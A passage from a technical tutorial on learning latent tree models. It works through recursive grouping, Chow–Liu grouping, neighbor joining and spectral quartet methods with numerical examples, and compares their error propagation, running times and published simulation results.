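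In the last four rows, the two differences are 1.386 apart, which is twice the length of the edge between $h$ and $g$. The first row is the tetrad constraint in another form, since $d_{13}-d_{23}=d_{14}-d_{24}$ rearranges to $d_{13}+d_{24}=d_{14}+d_{23}$. With more leaves, a constant difference means the constraint holds for the pair and any two other variables.

### Building the tree

The algorithm keeps a list of active variables and works in rounds:

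1. Make all the observed variables active.
2. Compute the differences and sort the active variables into families. Any two members of a family are either siblings or a leaf and its parent. A variable with no such relation stays on its own.
3. If a family includes a parent, keep the parent active and drop its children. Otherwise, add a hidden variable as the parent, make it active, and drop the children.
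4. Compute the distances from each new hidden variable to the other active variables.
5. Start another round if at least three active variables remain. If two remain, join them with an edge and stop. If one remains, stop.

The fourth step uses the earlier formula for the edge between a leaf and the centre of three leaves. If $i$ and $j$ are siblings under a new hidden variable $h$, that centre is $h$ for any third variable $k$, and in terms of distances the formula becomes

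$$d_{ih}=\tfrac12\,(d_{ij}+\Phi_{ijk}).$$

For $X_1$ this is $\tfrac12(0.580-0.134)=0.223$, which corresponds to an edge correlation of $e^{-0.223}=0.8$. The remaining 0.357 of $d_{12}$ is the distance from $X_2$ to $h$, so that edge has a correlation of 0.7. The same calculation for $X_3$ and $X_4$ gives distances of 0.105 and 0.511 from $g$, or correlations of 0.9 and 0.6.

The distance from $h$ to an old active variable $l$ is $d_{il}-d_{ih}$, where $i$ is any child of $h$. If the other variable is new as well, one subtracts the distance to its child too. For $h$ and $g$ this gives

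$$d_{hg}=d_{24}-d_{2h}-d_{4g}=1.561-0.357-0.511=0.693,$$

a correlation of 0.5. Only $h$ and $g$ are still active, so the algorithm joins them and stops. One round has recovered the tree and the strength of all five edges.

Most trees take more rounds, and a varying difference rules out a relation only for the current round. Choi and colleagues give an example with six observed variables, which we can call A to F, and three hidden variables, $u$, $v$ and $w$. The neighbours of $v$ are A, B and $w$, and D is a leaf attached to B. The other neighbours of $w$ are C and $u$, and E and F are leaves attached to $u$.

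In the first round, the algorithm finds that D is a child of B and that E and F are siblings, so it adds $u$. It does not group A with B, because D branches off at B while C, E and F branch off at $v$. After it drops D, the active variables are A, B, C and $u$. In the second round, A and B pass the test, as do C and $u$, so the algorithm adds $v$ and $w$. The algorithm thus finds that B is an observed variable inside the tree without anyone having to specify this in advance.

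The words "parent" and "child" describe the order in which the algorithm works, since the data do not determine the direction of the edges. The published version of the paper by Choi and colleagues takes the last remaining variable, or one of the last two, as the root. Later rounds do not necessarily find more abstract variables. In a hidden Markov model with 64 observations, where each end of the chain of hidden states has two leaves, only those two pairs of leaves are siblings at first. The first round therefore finds the hidden states at the two ends, the second finds the next ones in, and round 31 finds the two in the middle. All the hidden states have the same effective depth, and those in the middle are no more abstract than those at the ends.

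The running time also depends on the number of rounds. Each round computes at most about $p^3$ differences and removes the outer layer of the tree, so the number of rounds is at most proportional to the diameter, the number of edges on the longest path. Choi and colleagues therefore bound the running time by the diameter times $p^3$. The worst case is a chain, whose diameter grows in proportion to $p$, so the bound grows as $p^4$.

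A balanced tree with 64 leaves, in which every hidden variable has three neighbours, has 62 hidden variables, the same number as the chain. But the number of active variables halves each round, so the algorithm finishes in five rounds and computes about 142,000 differences, compared with about 1.05 million for the chain. In Choi and colleagues' simulations with 80 observed variables, recursive grouping took 10.2 seconds on average for a chain and 1.4 seconds for a tree with two hidden variables.

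### Working with estimated distances

Like Pearl's procedure, the exact algorithm relies on equalities that estimates almost never satisfy, so with real data it would find no siblings. Long distances cause the most trouble because they correspond to small correlations. Devroye and colleagues write the error in a distance as the logarithm of the ratio between the estimated and true correlations, so the same error in a correlation changes the distance more when the correlation is small. If an estimate is 0.03 too low, a correlation of 0.56 becomes 0.53 and the distance rises by 0.06. The same error turns 0.21 into 0.18 and raises the distance by 0.15.

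For Gaussian variables, the standard error of a correlation $r$ is about $(1-r^2)/\sqrt N$. Dividing by $|r|$ gives the approximate standard error of the distance:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat d)\approx\frac{1-r^2}{|r|\sqrt N}.$$

With 1,000 samples, the standard error of the estimated distance is 0.04 for $X_1$ and $X_2$, whose correlation is 0.56, and 0.14 for $X_2$ and $X_4$, whose correlation is 0.21. For a correlation of 0.05, it is 0.63, nearly the length of the edge between $h$ and $g$.

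Choi and colleagues therefore relax the algorithm in three ways. First, they use a third variable $k$ only if its estimated distances to $i$ and $j$ are both below a cut-off. In their simulations, the cut-off grows with the logarithm of the sample size. This is reasonable because, by the formula above, when the correlation $e^{-d}$ is weak, the standard error of the estimated distance is about $e^{d}/\sqrt N$. With four times as many samples, they can therefore measure a distance 0.69 longer with the same accuracy.

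However, a cut-off that is too strict can make the test accept false siblings. In the running example, a cut-off of 1.5 excludes only the distance between $X_2$ and $X_4$, which leaves $X_3$ as the only third variable for testing $X_1$ with $X_4$. A single difference can't vary, so the test accepts $X_1$ and $X_4$ as siblings even if all the distances are exact. The test is informative only when there are several nearby variables, which is more likely in a large tree than in one with four leaves.

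Second, they replace equality with a tolerance. For each pair, the algorithm subtracts the smallest difference from the largest and places the pair in one family if this range is below the tolerance. Suppose a sample gives correlations of 0.57 for $X_1$ and $X_2$, 0.34 for $X_1$ and $X_3$, 0.26 for $X_1$ and $X_4$, 0.32 for $X_2$ and $X_3$, 0.19 for $X_2$ and $X_4$, and 0.55 for $X_3$ and $X_4$. Each is within 0.02 of the true value, which is no larger than a typical error for 1,000 samples. The range is 0.25 for both pairs of siblings and 1.33 or 1.58 for the other pairs, so a tolerance of 0.5 easily separates siblings from non-siblings.

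This margin also shrinks as $h$ and $g$ become more alike. For unrelated pairs, the exact range is at least twice the length of the shortest edge between two branching points. If $h$ and $g$ had a correlation of 0.9, this minimum would be 0.21, less than the 0.25 that sampling error alone produced for the true siblings. No tolerance would reliably separate siblings from unrelated pairs without more data.

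Third, the relaxed algorithm averages the distances over all usable third variables, and over all siblings if there are more than two. In this sample, the estimated edge correlation between $X_1$ and $h$ is 0.78 using $X_3$ as the third variable and 0.88 using $X_4$. Averaging the distances gives 0.83. The estimates for the other four edges are 0.69, 0.90, 0.61 and 0.48, compared with true values of 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5.

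A final step removes hidden variables that are nearly copies of a neighbour. In the experiments, Choi and colleagues merge a hidden variable with its neighbour if the estimated correlation between the two is above 0.9. This removes spurious hidden variables but can also remove real ones. In the sample, the estimated correlation between $X_3$ and $g$ is 0.903, so the step would merge $g$ into $X_3$ and attach $X_4$ and $h$ directly to $X_3$. The number of hidden variables in the output depends partly on the threshold the analyst chooses.

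The tolerance is also hard to choose when there are few samples, and separate tests may conflict. For example, B may pass with both A and C, while A fails with C. Choi and colleagues therefore use a variant of k-means clustering in their experiments. Ordinary k-means divides items into a chosen number of clusters whose members are close together. Their variant uses the range for a pair to measure how far apart its members are, so it forms all the families together instead of accepting or rejecting each pair. They choose the number of clusters with the silhouette method, which compares how close each item is to its own cluster and to the nearest other one.

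### How early errors spread

With a suitable cut-off and tolerance, the probability that the relaxed algorithm returns the wrong tree goes to zero as the sample grows. With a limited sample, though, errors can carry forward, because later rounds depend on the distances and families from earlier rounds.

Suppose every distance between leaves is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. The distance from $X_1$ to $h$ is half the sum of one such distance and the difference between two others, so it can be wrong by $1.5\varepsilon$. The distance from $h$ to $g$ combines a leaf distance with two distances like the one from $X_1$ to $h$, so it can be wrong by $4\varepsilon$. The next round would use that distance as data.

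Zhang and Tan (2021) analyze how such errors propagate through the tree in *Robustifying Algorithms of Learning Latent Trees with Vector Variables*. Their error bound grows by a factor of 9/2 with each layer of hidden variables. Because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, keeping the same bound with one more layer takes about 20 times as many samples.

This may be too pessimistic, and Zhang and Tan acknowledge that a more careful analysis might improve the bound. One reason is that, in the running example, averaging cancels the differences used to place $X_1$ and $X_2$ when the algorithm computes the distance from $h$ to $g$. The largest possible error then falls from $4\varepsilon$ to $2\varepsilon$. But even an error that only doubled each round would grow about a thousandfold in ten rounds.

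Grouping nodes into a wrong family does more damage, because no later round can split the family. *Unsupervised learning of transcriptional regulatory networks via latent tree graphical models*, a 2016 paper that applies the algorithm to gene regulation, explains that each round determines the lowest layer of the tree and removes it from further consideration.

Suppose sampling error led the algorithm to group $X_1$ with $X_3$ and $X_2$ with $X_4$. To isolate the effect of this mistake, suppose also that all the distances it uses afterwards are exact. Using $X_2$ as the third variable places the parent of $X_1$ and $X_3$ at distance 0.223 from $X_1$, where $h$ is. Using $X_4$ places it at distance 0.916, where $g$ is. The algorithm averages the two distances, which puts the parent halfway between $h$ and $g$. The estimated distance between the two false parents is then −0.347, which would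 mean a correlation of 1.41. An analyst who saw this number would know that something had gone wrong. But the final step merges any hidden variable that is too close to its neighbour, so the algorithm returns a star with one hidden variable in place of $h$ and $g$.

The simulations fit this account. With 1,000 samples, recursive grouping recovered the tree with two hidden and 80 observed variables in all 200 runs, but it did much worse on the chain than Chow–Liu grouping, the paper's other algorithm.

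Errors grow more slowly in a method by Devroye and colleagues that uses the same distances. They start with two variables and sort all the others by the same difference, which shows where each one branches off the path between the two. They then split each resulting group in the same way. Every new distance is half of a combination of three others, one of which is always between two observed variables and so carries no accumulated error. The error after $R$ rounds is therefore at most $(1+R/2)\varepsilon$. After ten rounds this bound is $6\varepsilon$, whereas a factor of 9/2 per round would give more than three million times $\varepsilon$.

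Another solution is to run recursive grouping on fewer variables at a time, so that it needs fewer rounds. *Guaranteed Scalable Learning of Latent Tree Models* (2014) runs it in parallel on small groups of variables that are close together.

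## Chow–Liu grouping

Splitting the variables into small groups helps only if the variables in each group are close together in the hidden tree, which is unknown at the start. Chow–Liu grouping, the second algorithm of Choi and colleagues, takes its groups from a tree that joins only the observed variables. This tree is quick to find, and it is the hidden tree with some of its edges shrunk to points.

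### The best tree without hidden variables

In 1968, Chow and Liu published a method for finding the tree over the observed variables that best approximates a given distribution. They measured the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability and the model's. For any given tree $T$, the best model uses the true distribution of every pair joined by an edge. Its divergence from the true distribution $P$ is then

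$$D(P\,\|\,P_T)=C-\sum_{ij\,\in\,T}I_{ij},\qquad I_{ij}=E\left[\log\frac{P(x_i,x_j)}{P(x_i)\,P(x_j)}\right],$$

where $C$ is the same for every tree. $I_{ij}$ is the mutual information between the two variables, which is zero if they are independent and grows as they become more dependent.

The best tree is therefore the maximum spanning tree, the one whose edges have the largest total mutual information. One can find it by going through the pairs from highest mutual information to lowest, adding an edge unless the two variables are already connected. This takes on the order of $p^2\log p$ steps. When mutual information is estimated from a sample, the same procedure gives the tree with the highest likelihood.

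For Gaussian variables, $I_{ij}=-\tfrac12\log(1-r_{ij}^2)$, so ranking pairs by mutual information is the same as ranking them by absolute correlation. In the running example, the procedure joins $X_1$ to $X_2$ (0.56), $X_3$ to $X_4$ (0.54) and $X_1$ to $X_3$ (0.36). This gives the chain 2–1–3–4, which fits as well as any tree over the four leaves. The chain reproduces those three correlations exactly but underestimates the others. For $X_2$ and $X_3$ it gives $0.56\times0.36=0.20$ instead of 0.315, and for $X_2$ and $X_4$ it gives 0.11 instead of 0.21.

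The chain is also the minimum spanning tree, the one with the smallest total information distance, because information distance falls as correlation rises. Choi and colleagues show that the Chow–Liu tree and the minimum spanning tree are the same for Gaussian variables and for discrete variables that are uniform and change to every other state with equal probability. The trees can differ for other discrete variables. Two words that each appear in half of all documents and correlate at 0.3 have a mutual information of 0.046. Two words that each appear in 1% of documents and correlate at 0.4 have a mutual information of only 0.013, although the information distance between them is shorter. Choi and colleagues say that the trees cannot differ for binary variables, but this example shows that they can when some words are rarer than others. The rest of the method relies on distances, so Choi and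 colleagues use the minimum spanning tree in the general discrete case.

### Surrogates

The surrogate of a hidden variable is the observed variable closest to it in information distance, or equivalently the one most strongly correlated with it. In the example, $h$ correlates with $X_1$ to $X_4$ at 0.8, 0.7, 0.45 and 0.3, so its surrogate is $X_1$. $g$ correlates with the same variables at 0.4, 0.35, 0.9 and 0.6, so its surrogate is $X_3$.

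Merging each hidden variable into its surrogate turns the edge from $h$ to $X_2$ into an edge from $X_1$ to $X_2$, the edge from $h$ to $g$ into one from $X_1$ to $X_3$, and the edge from $g$ to $X_4$ into one from $X_3$ to $X_4$. The result is again the chain 2–1–3–4. Choi and colleagues prove that merging always produces the minimum spanning tree.

To see why, we can cut the edge between $h$ and $g$, which leaves $X_1$ and $X_2$ on one side and $X_3$ and $X_4$ on the other. Every path between the two sides passes through $h$ and $g$, so the shortest one runs from the surrogate of $h$ to the surrogate of $g$. A minimum spanning tree must include the shortest link between the two sides, because otherwise swapping it in would shorten the tree. The same argument works for any edge whose two ends have different surrogates. Every node on the path from a hidden variable to its surrogate also has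 that surrogate, so each merger shrinks one connected piece of the tree.

The same result helps with noisy measurements. If the data contain only a noisy copy of each variable, and every variable is closest to its own copy, the spanning tree of the copies has the right shape. The tree can be wrong when this condition fails. Suppose that A, B and C form a chain with edge correlations of 0.9, and that the copies of A and C correlate with their originals at 0.95, but the copy of B correlates with B at only 0.5. B is then closer to the copy of A, with a correlation of 0.855, than to its own copy. The spanning tree joins the copies of A and C, which have a correlation of 0.73, and attaches the copy of B at the end, although B lies between A and C. *Robust estimation of tree structured models* characterizes when the Chow–Liu method finds the right tree from such data, for Gaussian variables and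 for a standard binary model.

### Restoring the hidden variables

Chow–Liu grouping reverses the mergers one surrogate at a time:

1. Build the minimum spanning tree over the observed variables.
2. List its internal nodes.
3. Take one of these nodes together with its neighbours in the current tree, and run recursive grouping on that set alone.
4. Replace the edges among them with the small tree that recursive grouping returns.
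5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the remaining nodes on the list.

In the chain 2–1–3–4, the internal nodes are $X_1$ and $X_3$. Chow–Liu grouping starts with $X_1$ and its neighbours, $X_2$ and $X_3$. Recursive grouping finds that all three are siblings and adds the hidden variable $h$, at distances of 0.223, 0.357 and 0.799 from $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$. $X_4$ is still attached to $X_3$.

The neighbours of $X_3$ are now $h$ and $X_4$. The distance from $h$ to $X_4$ is $d_{14}-d_{1h}=1.204$. Recursive grouping again finds three siblings, and the new hidden variable is at distance

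$$\tfrac12\,(d_{34}+d_{3h}-d_{4h})=\tfrac12\,(0.616+0.799-1.204)=0.105$$

from $X_3$. That is $g$, with the correct edge correlation of 0.9. The remaining distances are 0.511 to $X_4$ and 0.693 to $h$, so the two steps have restored the whole tree.

Each sibling test here had only one third variable to use, which is enough for three nodes because they always have a single centre. After each step, the current tree is the true tree, except that each surrogate still on the list is merged with its hidden variables. Choi and colleagues use this property to prove that the algorithm returns the correct tree when the distances are exact. If one observed variable is the surrogate of several hidden variables, a single step restores them all.

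Building the spanning tree takes time on the order of $p^2\log p$, and the local steps take time on the order of the number of internal nodes times the cube of the largest number of neighbours. In a hidden Markov model with 80 observations, where every hidden state is closest to its own observation, the spanning tree is a chain. Each of its 78 internal nodes has two neighbours, so the local steps compute 234 differences, compared with about 2.6 million for recursive grouping on all 80 variables. Chow–Liu grouping does not reduce the number of differences for a star, because the spanning tree has one internal node with every other variable as a neighbour.

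When all the observed variables are leaves and every hidden variable has its surrogate attached directly to it, the local steps don't need distances. They only replace each internal node of the spanning tree with a hidden variable and attach the old node to it. Choi and colleagues call this version Chow–Liu Blind. *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) uses a similar construction, the hidden Chow–Liu tree, in models designed to calculate probabilities quickly. This construction replaces every node of the Chow–Liu tree with a hidden variable and attaches the observed variable below it. Such a model starts with one hidden variable per observed variable whatever the data, so the number of hidden variables is not evidence of how many hidden causes there are.

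### Mistakes in the spanning tree

A spanning tree built from estimated distances may be wrong. Zhang and Tan show that it is correct if every estimate is off by less than half the smallest gap between a hidden variable's nearest and second-nearest observed variables. For $h$ that gap is 0.134, so the condition requires every error to be below 0.067. With 1,000 samples, the standard errors in the example range from 0.04 to 0.14, so the condition will often fail.

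Many of these mistakes are harmless. If $X_2$ appeared closer to $X_3$ than $X_1$ did, the spanning tree would be the chain 1–2–3–4. The first local step would then use $X_2$ and its neighbours $X_1$ and $X_3$, the same three variables as before, and would find $h$ again. Zhang and Tan point out that it doesn't matter which observed variable replaces a hidden one, as long as every hidden variable between the two also merges into that observed variable.

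Other mistakes in the spanning tree are permanent. In the earlier case, $X_1$ and $X_3$ are good measurements and $X_2$ and $X_4$ are poor ones. $X_2$ correlates with $X_1$ at 0.18 and with $X_3$ at 0.144, while $X_4$ correlates with $X_3$ at 0.18 and with $X_1$ at 0.144. With 1,000 samples, the difference is about one standard error. If sampling error reverses the order in both comparisons, the spanning tree is the chain 2–3–1–4. The local steps then return a star with one hidden variable, even if they use exact distances, because none of them uses all four leaves together.

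### Neighbor joining

The main rival is neighbor joining, which biologists have used since 1987. It also starts from pairwise distances and works from the leaves inward. Among $n$ active variables, it joins the pair with the smallest value of

$$Q_{ij}=(n-2)\,d_{ij}-\sum_k d_{ik}-\sum_k d_{jk},$$

puts a new hidden variable above the two, and repeats. Subtracting the sums corrects for leaves that are far from everything, such as poor measurements, which is why the method doesn't simply join the two closest variables. In the running example, $Q$ is −5.17 for the two true pairs and −3.78 for the other four.

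Neighbor joining always combines two variables, so every hidden variable in its output has exactly three neighbours. It can only represent a node with more neighbours as a cluster of hidden variables joined by very short edges. It also places every observed variable at a leaf. Choi and colleagues therefore then merge nodes joined by very short edges, as they do for recursive grouping.

The sums in $Q$ include all distances, even the long ones that are hardest to estimate. A theorem by Atteson guarantees the right tree if every estimated distance is within half the length of the shortest edge of its true value. In a hidden Markov model with 78 hidden states and edge correlations of 0.5, the observations at the two ends correlate at about $10^{-24}$, and no realistic sample would be large enough to estimate that distance.

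Chow–Liu grouping can use neighbor joining instead of recursive grouping in its local steps, where long distances matter less.

### The simulated comparison

Choi and colleagues compared recursive grouping, neighbor joining, and Chow–Liu grouping with each of the first two as its local step. They generated Gaussian data from three trees and drew every edge correlation uniformly between 0.2 and 0.8. Each result is an average over 200 runs with different correlations. The table gives the running times in seconds, averaged over all sample sizes.

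| Tree | Hidden | Observed | Recursive grouping | Neighbor joining | Chow–Liu with recursive grouping | Chow–Liu with neighbor joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double star | 2 | 80 | 1.43 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Hidden Markov chain | 78 | 80 | 10.16 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 5-complete tree | 25 | 81 | 7.91 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Recursive grouping was the most accurate method on the double star, recovering the exact tree in every run with 1,000 samples. Chow–Liu grouping is at a disadvantage here because the best surrogate candidates are nearly tied. If two leaves correlate with the same hidden variable at 0.79 and 0.78, sampling error largely determines which of the two each remaining leaf attaches to. The spanning tree then splits the star between two internal nodes, and the local steps may add a hidden variable for each.

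On the hidden Markov chain, Chow–Liu grouping was much more accurate than recursive grouping and about a hundred times faster. Its local sets are small on a chain, so errors have few rounds in which to grow. Neighbor joining was the fastest method on every tree but was particularly poor at recovering the chain. Zhang and Tan later proved a consistent result, that starting from the spanning tree reduces their bound on the required sample size from exponential to logarithmic in the chain's diameter, if the largest distance between nodes is held fixed. In a real chain that distance grows with length, so the logarithmic bound makes long chains look easier than they are.

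The 5-complete tree has an observed variable at its centre, joined to five hidden variables. Each of these is joined to four more hidden variables, each of which has four leaves. No method recovered this tree reliably. Chow–Liu grouping with neighbor joining found the exact tree most often, while the output of the version with recursive grouping needed the fewest corrections on average to match the true tree.

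The two hidden layers make the task hard because the upper layer has only a weak effect on the correlations between leaves. If every edge correlation is 0.5, leaves under the same lower hidden variable correlate at 0.25, leaves that share only an upper hidden variable at 0.06, and leaves in different branches of the centre at 0.02. With 1,000 samples, the standard error of each correlation is about 0.03, so a single pair of leaves gives little information about the upper layer. In the double star, the method only has to distinguish 0.25 from 0.125.

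Exact recovery is also a strict criterion for a tree with many hidden variables, because one misplaced edge counts as complete failure. A method that placed each of the 25 hidden variables correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, would recover the whole tree in only 28% of runs.

### When no tree fits exactly

Real data such as share prices and newsgroup posts don't come from an exact tree, and adding hidden variables will usually improve the fit a little even when they correspond to nothing. Choi and colleagues therefore also give a regularized version that adds hidden variables only if they improve the Bayesian information criterion,

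$$\text{BIC}=\log L-\frac{\kappa}{2}\log N,$$

where $L$ is the likelihood and $\kappa$ the number of free parameters. The algorithm builds the small tree for every internal node of the spanning tree, adds the one that gives the highest BIC, and continues until no addition raises the score. To keep this fast, it draws values for each new hidden variable from the fitted model and treats them as data when scoring the next addition. The analyst can also stop at a chosen number of hidden variables.

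In the running example, adding $h$ to the chain raises the expected log-likelihood by 0.0109 per sample and adds one parameter. The gain exceeds the penalty once there are about 255 samples. Adding $g$ afterwards raises the expected log-likelihood by only 0.0020 per sample, which exceeds the penalty only at about 1,900 samples. With 1,000 samples, the regularized algorithm would therefore usually add $h$ and leave out $g$, although both are in the true tree. $X_3$ correlates with $g$ at 0.9, so using $X_3$ in place of $g$ lowers the likelihood only slightly.

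The criterion thus favours a simple model that predicts well, and the number of hidden variables in the chosen model depends on the sample size and other settings. *Unsupervised learning of transcriptional regulatory networks via latent tree graphical models* combines the criterion with a rule that merges a hidden variable with an observed gene when their correlation exceeds about 0.39. The researchers chose that threshold because it left 90 hidden variables, close to the number of regulatory proteins in the data they used for labelling, so the count is not independent evidence of how many regulators there are.

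### Graphs with long cycles

Anandkumar and Valluvan (2013), in *Learning Loopy Graphical Models with Latent Variables*, extend Chow–Liu grouping to graphs that look like trees locally because all their cycles are long. Their method builds a separate spanning tree around each observed variable, using only the variables within a chosen distance $r$, and takes the union of these trees. The union may contain cycles. The method then restores the hidden variables in each neighbourhood as before.

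One example is a ring of hidden variables, each with two observed leaves. Two paths connect any two variables on the ring, so distances don't add up exactly, but the longer path has little effect on the distance between variables that are close together. In a ring of 20 hidden variables with edge correlations of 0.2, one path between neighbours is a single edge with a correlation of 0.2, and the other has 19 edges whose correlations multiply to about $5\times10^{-14}$. Each local spanning tree is a chain, the union of the chains is a ring of observed variables, and the local steps then recover the hidden ring. Merging the spanning trees before adding hidden variables avoids having to decide which unlabelled hidden variables in different pieces are the same.

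The guarantee requires weak long-range dependence and cycles that are long compared with the distance from the hidden variables to the data. If all edges are equally strong, the shortest cycle must be more than eight times that distance. For binary variables, the number of neighbours times the strength of the strongest edge must also be below one. Each hidden variable in the ring has four neighbours, so the edge correlations must be below about 0.25, compared with the 0.8 allowed in the tree simulations. Anandkumar and Valluvan note that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

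The learned graph also depends on $r$, because a large value produces a tree and a small one can produce many short cycles. In simulations on a ring whose shortest cycle had ten edges, the smallest $r$ tested added many extra hidden variables and edges and lowered the BIC.

A graph with cycles can place a word under two topics. But two topics that share two words form a cycle of only four edges, which is too short for the guarantee to hold, so the guarantee does not cover most latent hierarchies.

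## Spectral and tensor methods

A distance reduces each edge to one number. This loses little when every variable is a single Gaussian measurement, but it can lose more when a node is a list of measurements or a variable with many states. Suppose $h$ and $g$ each consist of two independent quantities, where the first is identical in both nodes and the second has a correlation of 0.5 between them. An analyst who looked only at the first would mistake $h$ and $g$ for the same variable.

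Spectral methods avoid this by using the singular values or eigenvalues of whole matrices. They recover the tree from pairs of leaves. Tensor methods use triples of leaves to recover the probabilities that pairs do not determine.

### Singular values in place of a correlation

When nodes are written as vectors, the matrix $\Sigma_{ij}=E[x_i x_j^\top]$ takes the place of the correlation between two nodes. A discrete variable is written as a vector with a one in the position of its current state and zeros elsewhere, so for two discrete variables $\Sigma_{ij}$ is the table of their joint probabilities. The singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions. The rank of the matrix is the number of nonzero singular values.

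If two leaves with ten states each depend on each other only through a hidden variable with three states, their ten-by-ten joint probability table has rank at most three. Its determinant is therefore zero and the determinant distance is infinite, but the product of the top three singular values can still be positive.

In the opening example, suppose that $X_1$ and $X_2$ measure both quantities in $h$, and $X_3$ and $X_4$ measure both in $g$, each with a correlation of 0.8. For two leaves on the same side, both singular values are 0.64. For leaves on opposite sides, they are 0.64 and 0.32. If we use only the largest singular value, all three pairings of the leaves have the same product, 0.41, as in a star. If we multiply both singular values, the correct pairing gives 0.168 and the others give 0.042. The ratio is 0.25, the square of the one correlation that distinguishes $h$ from $g$.

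Anandkumar and colleagues prove that this comparison works under four conditions, where $K$ is the length of every hidden vector:

1. The average of each node is a linear function of its parent. For a hidden child $g$ of $h$, $E[g\mid h]=A_{gh}h$, and for a leaf $x$, $E[x\mid h]=C_{xh}h$.
2. No edge loses a component of a hidden vector. All the matrices $A_{gh}$, $C_{xh}$ and $E[hh^\top]$ have rank $K$.
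3. Every hidden variable has at least three neighbours, and no two hidden variables are copies of each other. For some $\rho_{\max}<1$, every pair satisfies
$$\rho_{hg}^2=\frac{\det(E[hg^\top])^2}{\det(E[hh^\top])\,\det(E[gg^\top])}\le\rho_{\max}^2.$$
4. Every hidden variable has usable leaves in three directions. Removing it splits the tree into subtrees, and from any three of these one can choose a leaf each so that $\sigma_K(\Sigma_{ij})\ge\gamma_{\min}>0$ for all three pairs.

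Discrete variables always satisfy the linearity condition when written as vectors of zeros and ones. The non-redundancy condition extends Pearl's rule against perfect dependence, and it holds if $h$ and $g$ differ in even one direction. The last condition determines how much data the method needs. In the running example with scalar variables, $\gamma_{\min}$ is 0.24, because the best three leaves around $g$ are $X_1$, $X_3$ and $X_4$, and the weakest correlation among them is 0.24.

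### The spectral quartet test

The test takes four leaves, an estimate $\hat\Sigma_{ij}$ for each pair, and a margin $\Delta_{ij}$ for the error in that estimate. It returns the pairing of $i$ with $j$ and $i'$ with $j'$ if

$$\prod_{s=1}^{K}\big[\sigma_s(\hat\Sigma_{ij})-\Delta_{ij}\big]_+\big[\sigma_s(\hat\Sigma_{i'j'})-\Delta_{i'j'}\big]_+\;>\;\prod_{s=1}^{K}\big(\sigma_s(\hat\Sigma_{i'j})+\Delta_{i'j}\big)\big(\sigma_s(\hat\Sigma_{ij'})+\Delta_{ij'}\big),$$

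where $[a]_+$ is $a$ or zero, whichever is larger. The left side is the lowest plausible value for the proposed pairing, and the right side is the highest plausible value for a rival. If no pairing passes, the test abstains.

A pairing only has to beat one of the other two, because the true product for a wrong pairing is never larger than the true product for either of the others. So if every true singular value lies within its margin, any pairing the test returns is correct. For a star, all three true products are equal, so the test should never return a pairing.

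When $K=1$ and the variables are standardized, the only singular value is the absolute correlation. With margins of zero, the test reduces to comparing $|r_{12}r_{34}|$ with $|r_{13}r_{24}|$, the products used in the tetrad constraint.

In the running example, suppose the estimates equal the true correlations and we set every margin $\Delta$ to $3/\sqrt N$, about three standard errors for a weak correlation. The inequality is then $(0.56-\Delta)(0.54-\Delta)>(0.24+\Delta)(0.315+\Delta)$, which holds for any margin below 0.137, so the test gives an answer once there are about 480 samples. If the correlation between $h$ and $g$ were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the margin would have to be below 0.027, which requires about 12,000 samples.

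Anandkumar and colleagues also give a general rule for how small the margins must be. In this example, the rule requires a margin below 0.026, about a fifth of the largest margin the test can tolerate, so following the rule takes roughly 27 times as many samples as necessary. They say that in practice one uses a single margin for all pairs and tunes it.

### Spectral recursive grouping

Because the quartet test may not return an answer, spectral recursive grouping uses it only to rule groupings out. Like recursive grouping, it builds the tree from the leaves inward, and it keeps a list of the subtrees built so far.

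Before joining subtrees $u$ and $v$, the algorithm checks whether either should join another subtree first. It tests four leaves, one from $u$, one from $v$ and one from each of two other subtrees. If the test pairs the leaf from $u$ with one of the outside leaves, $u$ and $v$ can't join yet. If the test abstains, it doesn't rule out the join. Among the remaining pairs, the algorithm joins the one whose leaves have the largest $\sigma_K$, so it rarely relies on weak correlations.

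The algorithm then decides whether the joined pair needs a new hidden variable. In the five-leaf example, it first joins $X_1$ with $X_2$ under $h$, and $X_3$ with $X_4$ under $g$. The strongest remaining candidate pair is $h$ and $X_5$. To find out whether $X_5$ is a child of $h$, the algorithm checks whether $X_5$ could be a sibling of each of $h$'s current children, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Because $X_1$, $X_2$, $X_3$ and $X_5$ form a star, the test returns no result and $X_5$ becomes a third child of $h$.

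The same step would miss a hidden variable very close to $h$, because the test would abstain there too. The method therefore tends to return fewer hidden variables when data is limited. Every test uses observed leaves, so the algorithm never estimates a distance to a hidden variable and avoids the growing distance errors of ordinary recursive grouping.

### Spectral neighbor joining

Testing quartets separately is slow, and it wastes information because each test ignores all the other leaves. In *Spectral neighbor joining for reconstruction of latent tree models*, Jaffe, Amsel and colleagues (2020) test many quartets with one matrix. They turn each distance back into an affinity, $R_{ij}=e^{-d_{ij}}$, which for Gaussian and binary variables is the absolute correlation. For a set $A$ of leaves, they form the matrix $R^A$, with a row for each leaf in $A$ and a column for each leaf outside it.

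This matrix has rank one exactly when a single edge separates $A$ from the other leaves. Its rows are then proportional, like those of the two-by-two table in the tetrad constraint. If no single edge separates $A$ from the other leaves, some quartet violates the constraint, so the rank is at least two.

A matrix of estimated affinities almost always has full rank, so the algorithm uses the second singular value to measure how far the matrix is from rank one. It starts with every leaf as its own set, merges the two sets whose union has the smallest second singular value, and repeats until three sets remain. In the earlier sample of 1,000 for the running example, the second singular value is 0.03 for $X_1$ and $X_2$, 0.27 for $X_1$ and $X_3$, and 0.30 for $X_1$ and $X_4$.

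With exact affinities, the square of this singular value is proportional to the sum of squared tetrad differences divided by $\sigma_1^2$, where the sum is over all quartets with two leaves in $A$ and two outside. A version that used the worst quartet instead of the sum was about as accurate in simulations but took much longer.

Unlike neighbor joining, the method avoids the logarithms that magnify errors in weak correlations, so leaves that are far apart add little noise to $R^A$.

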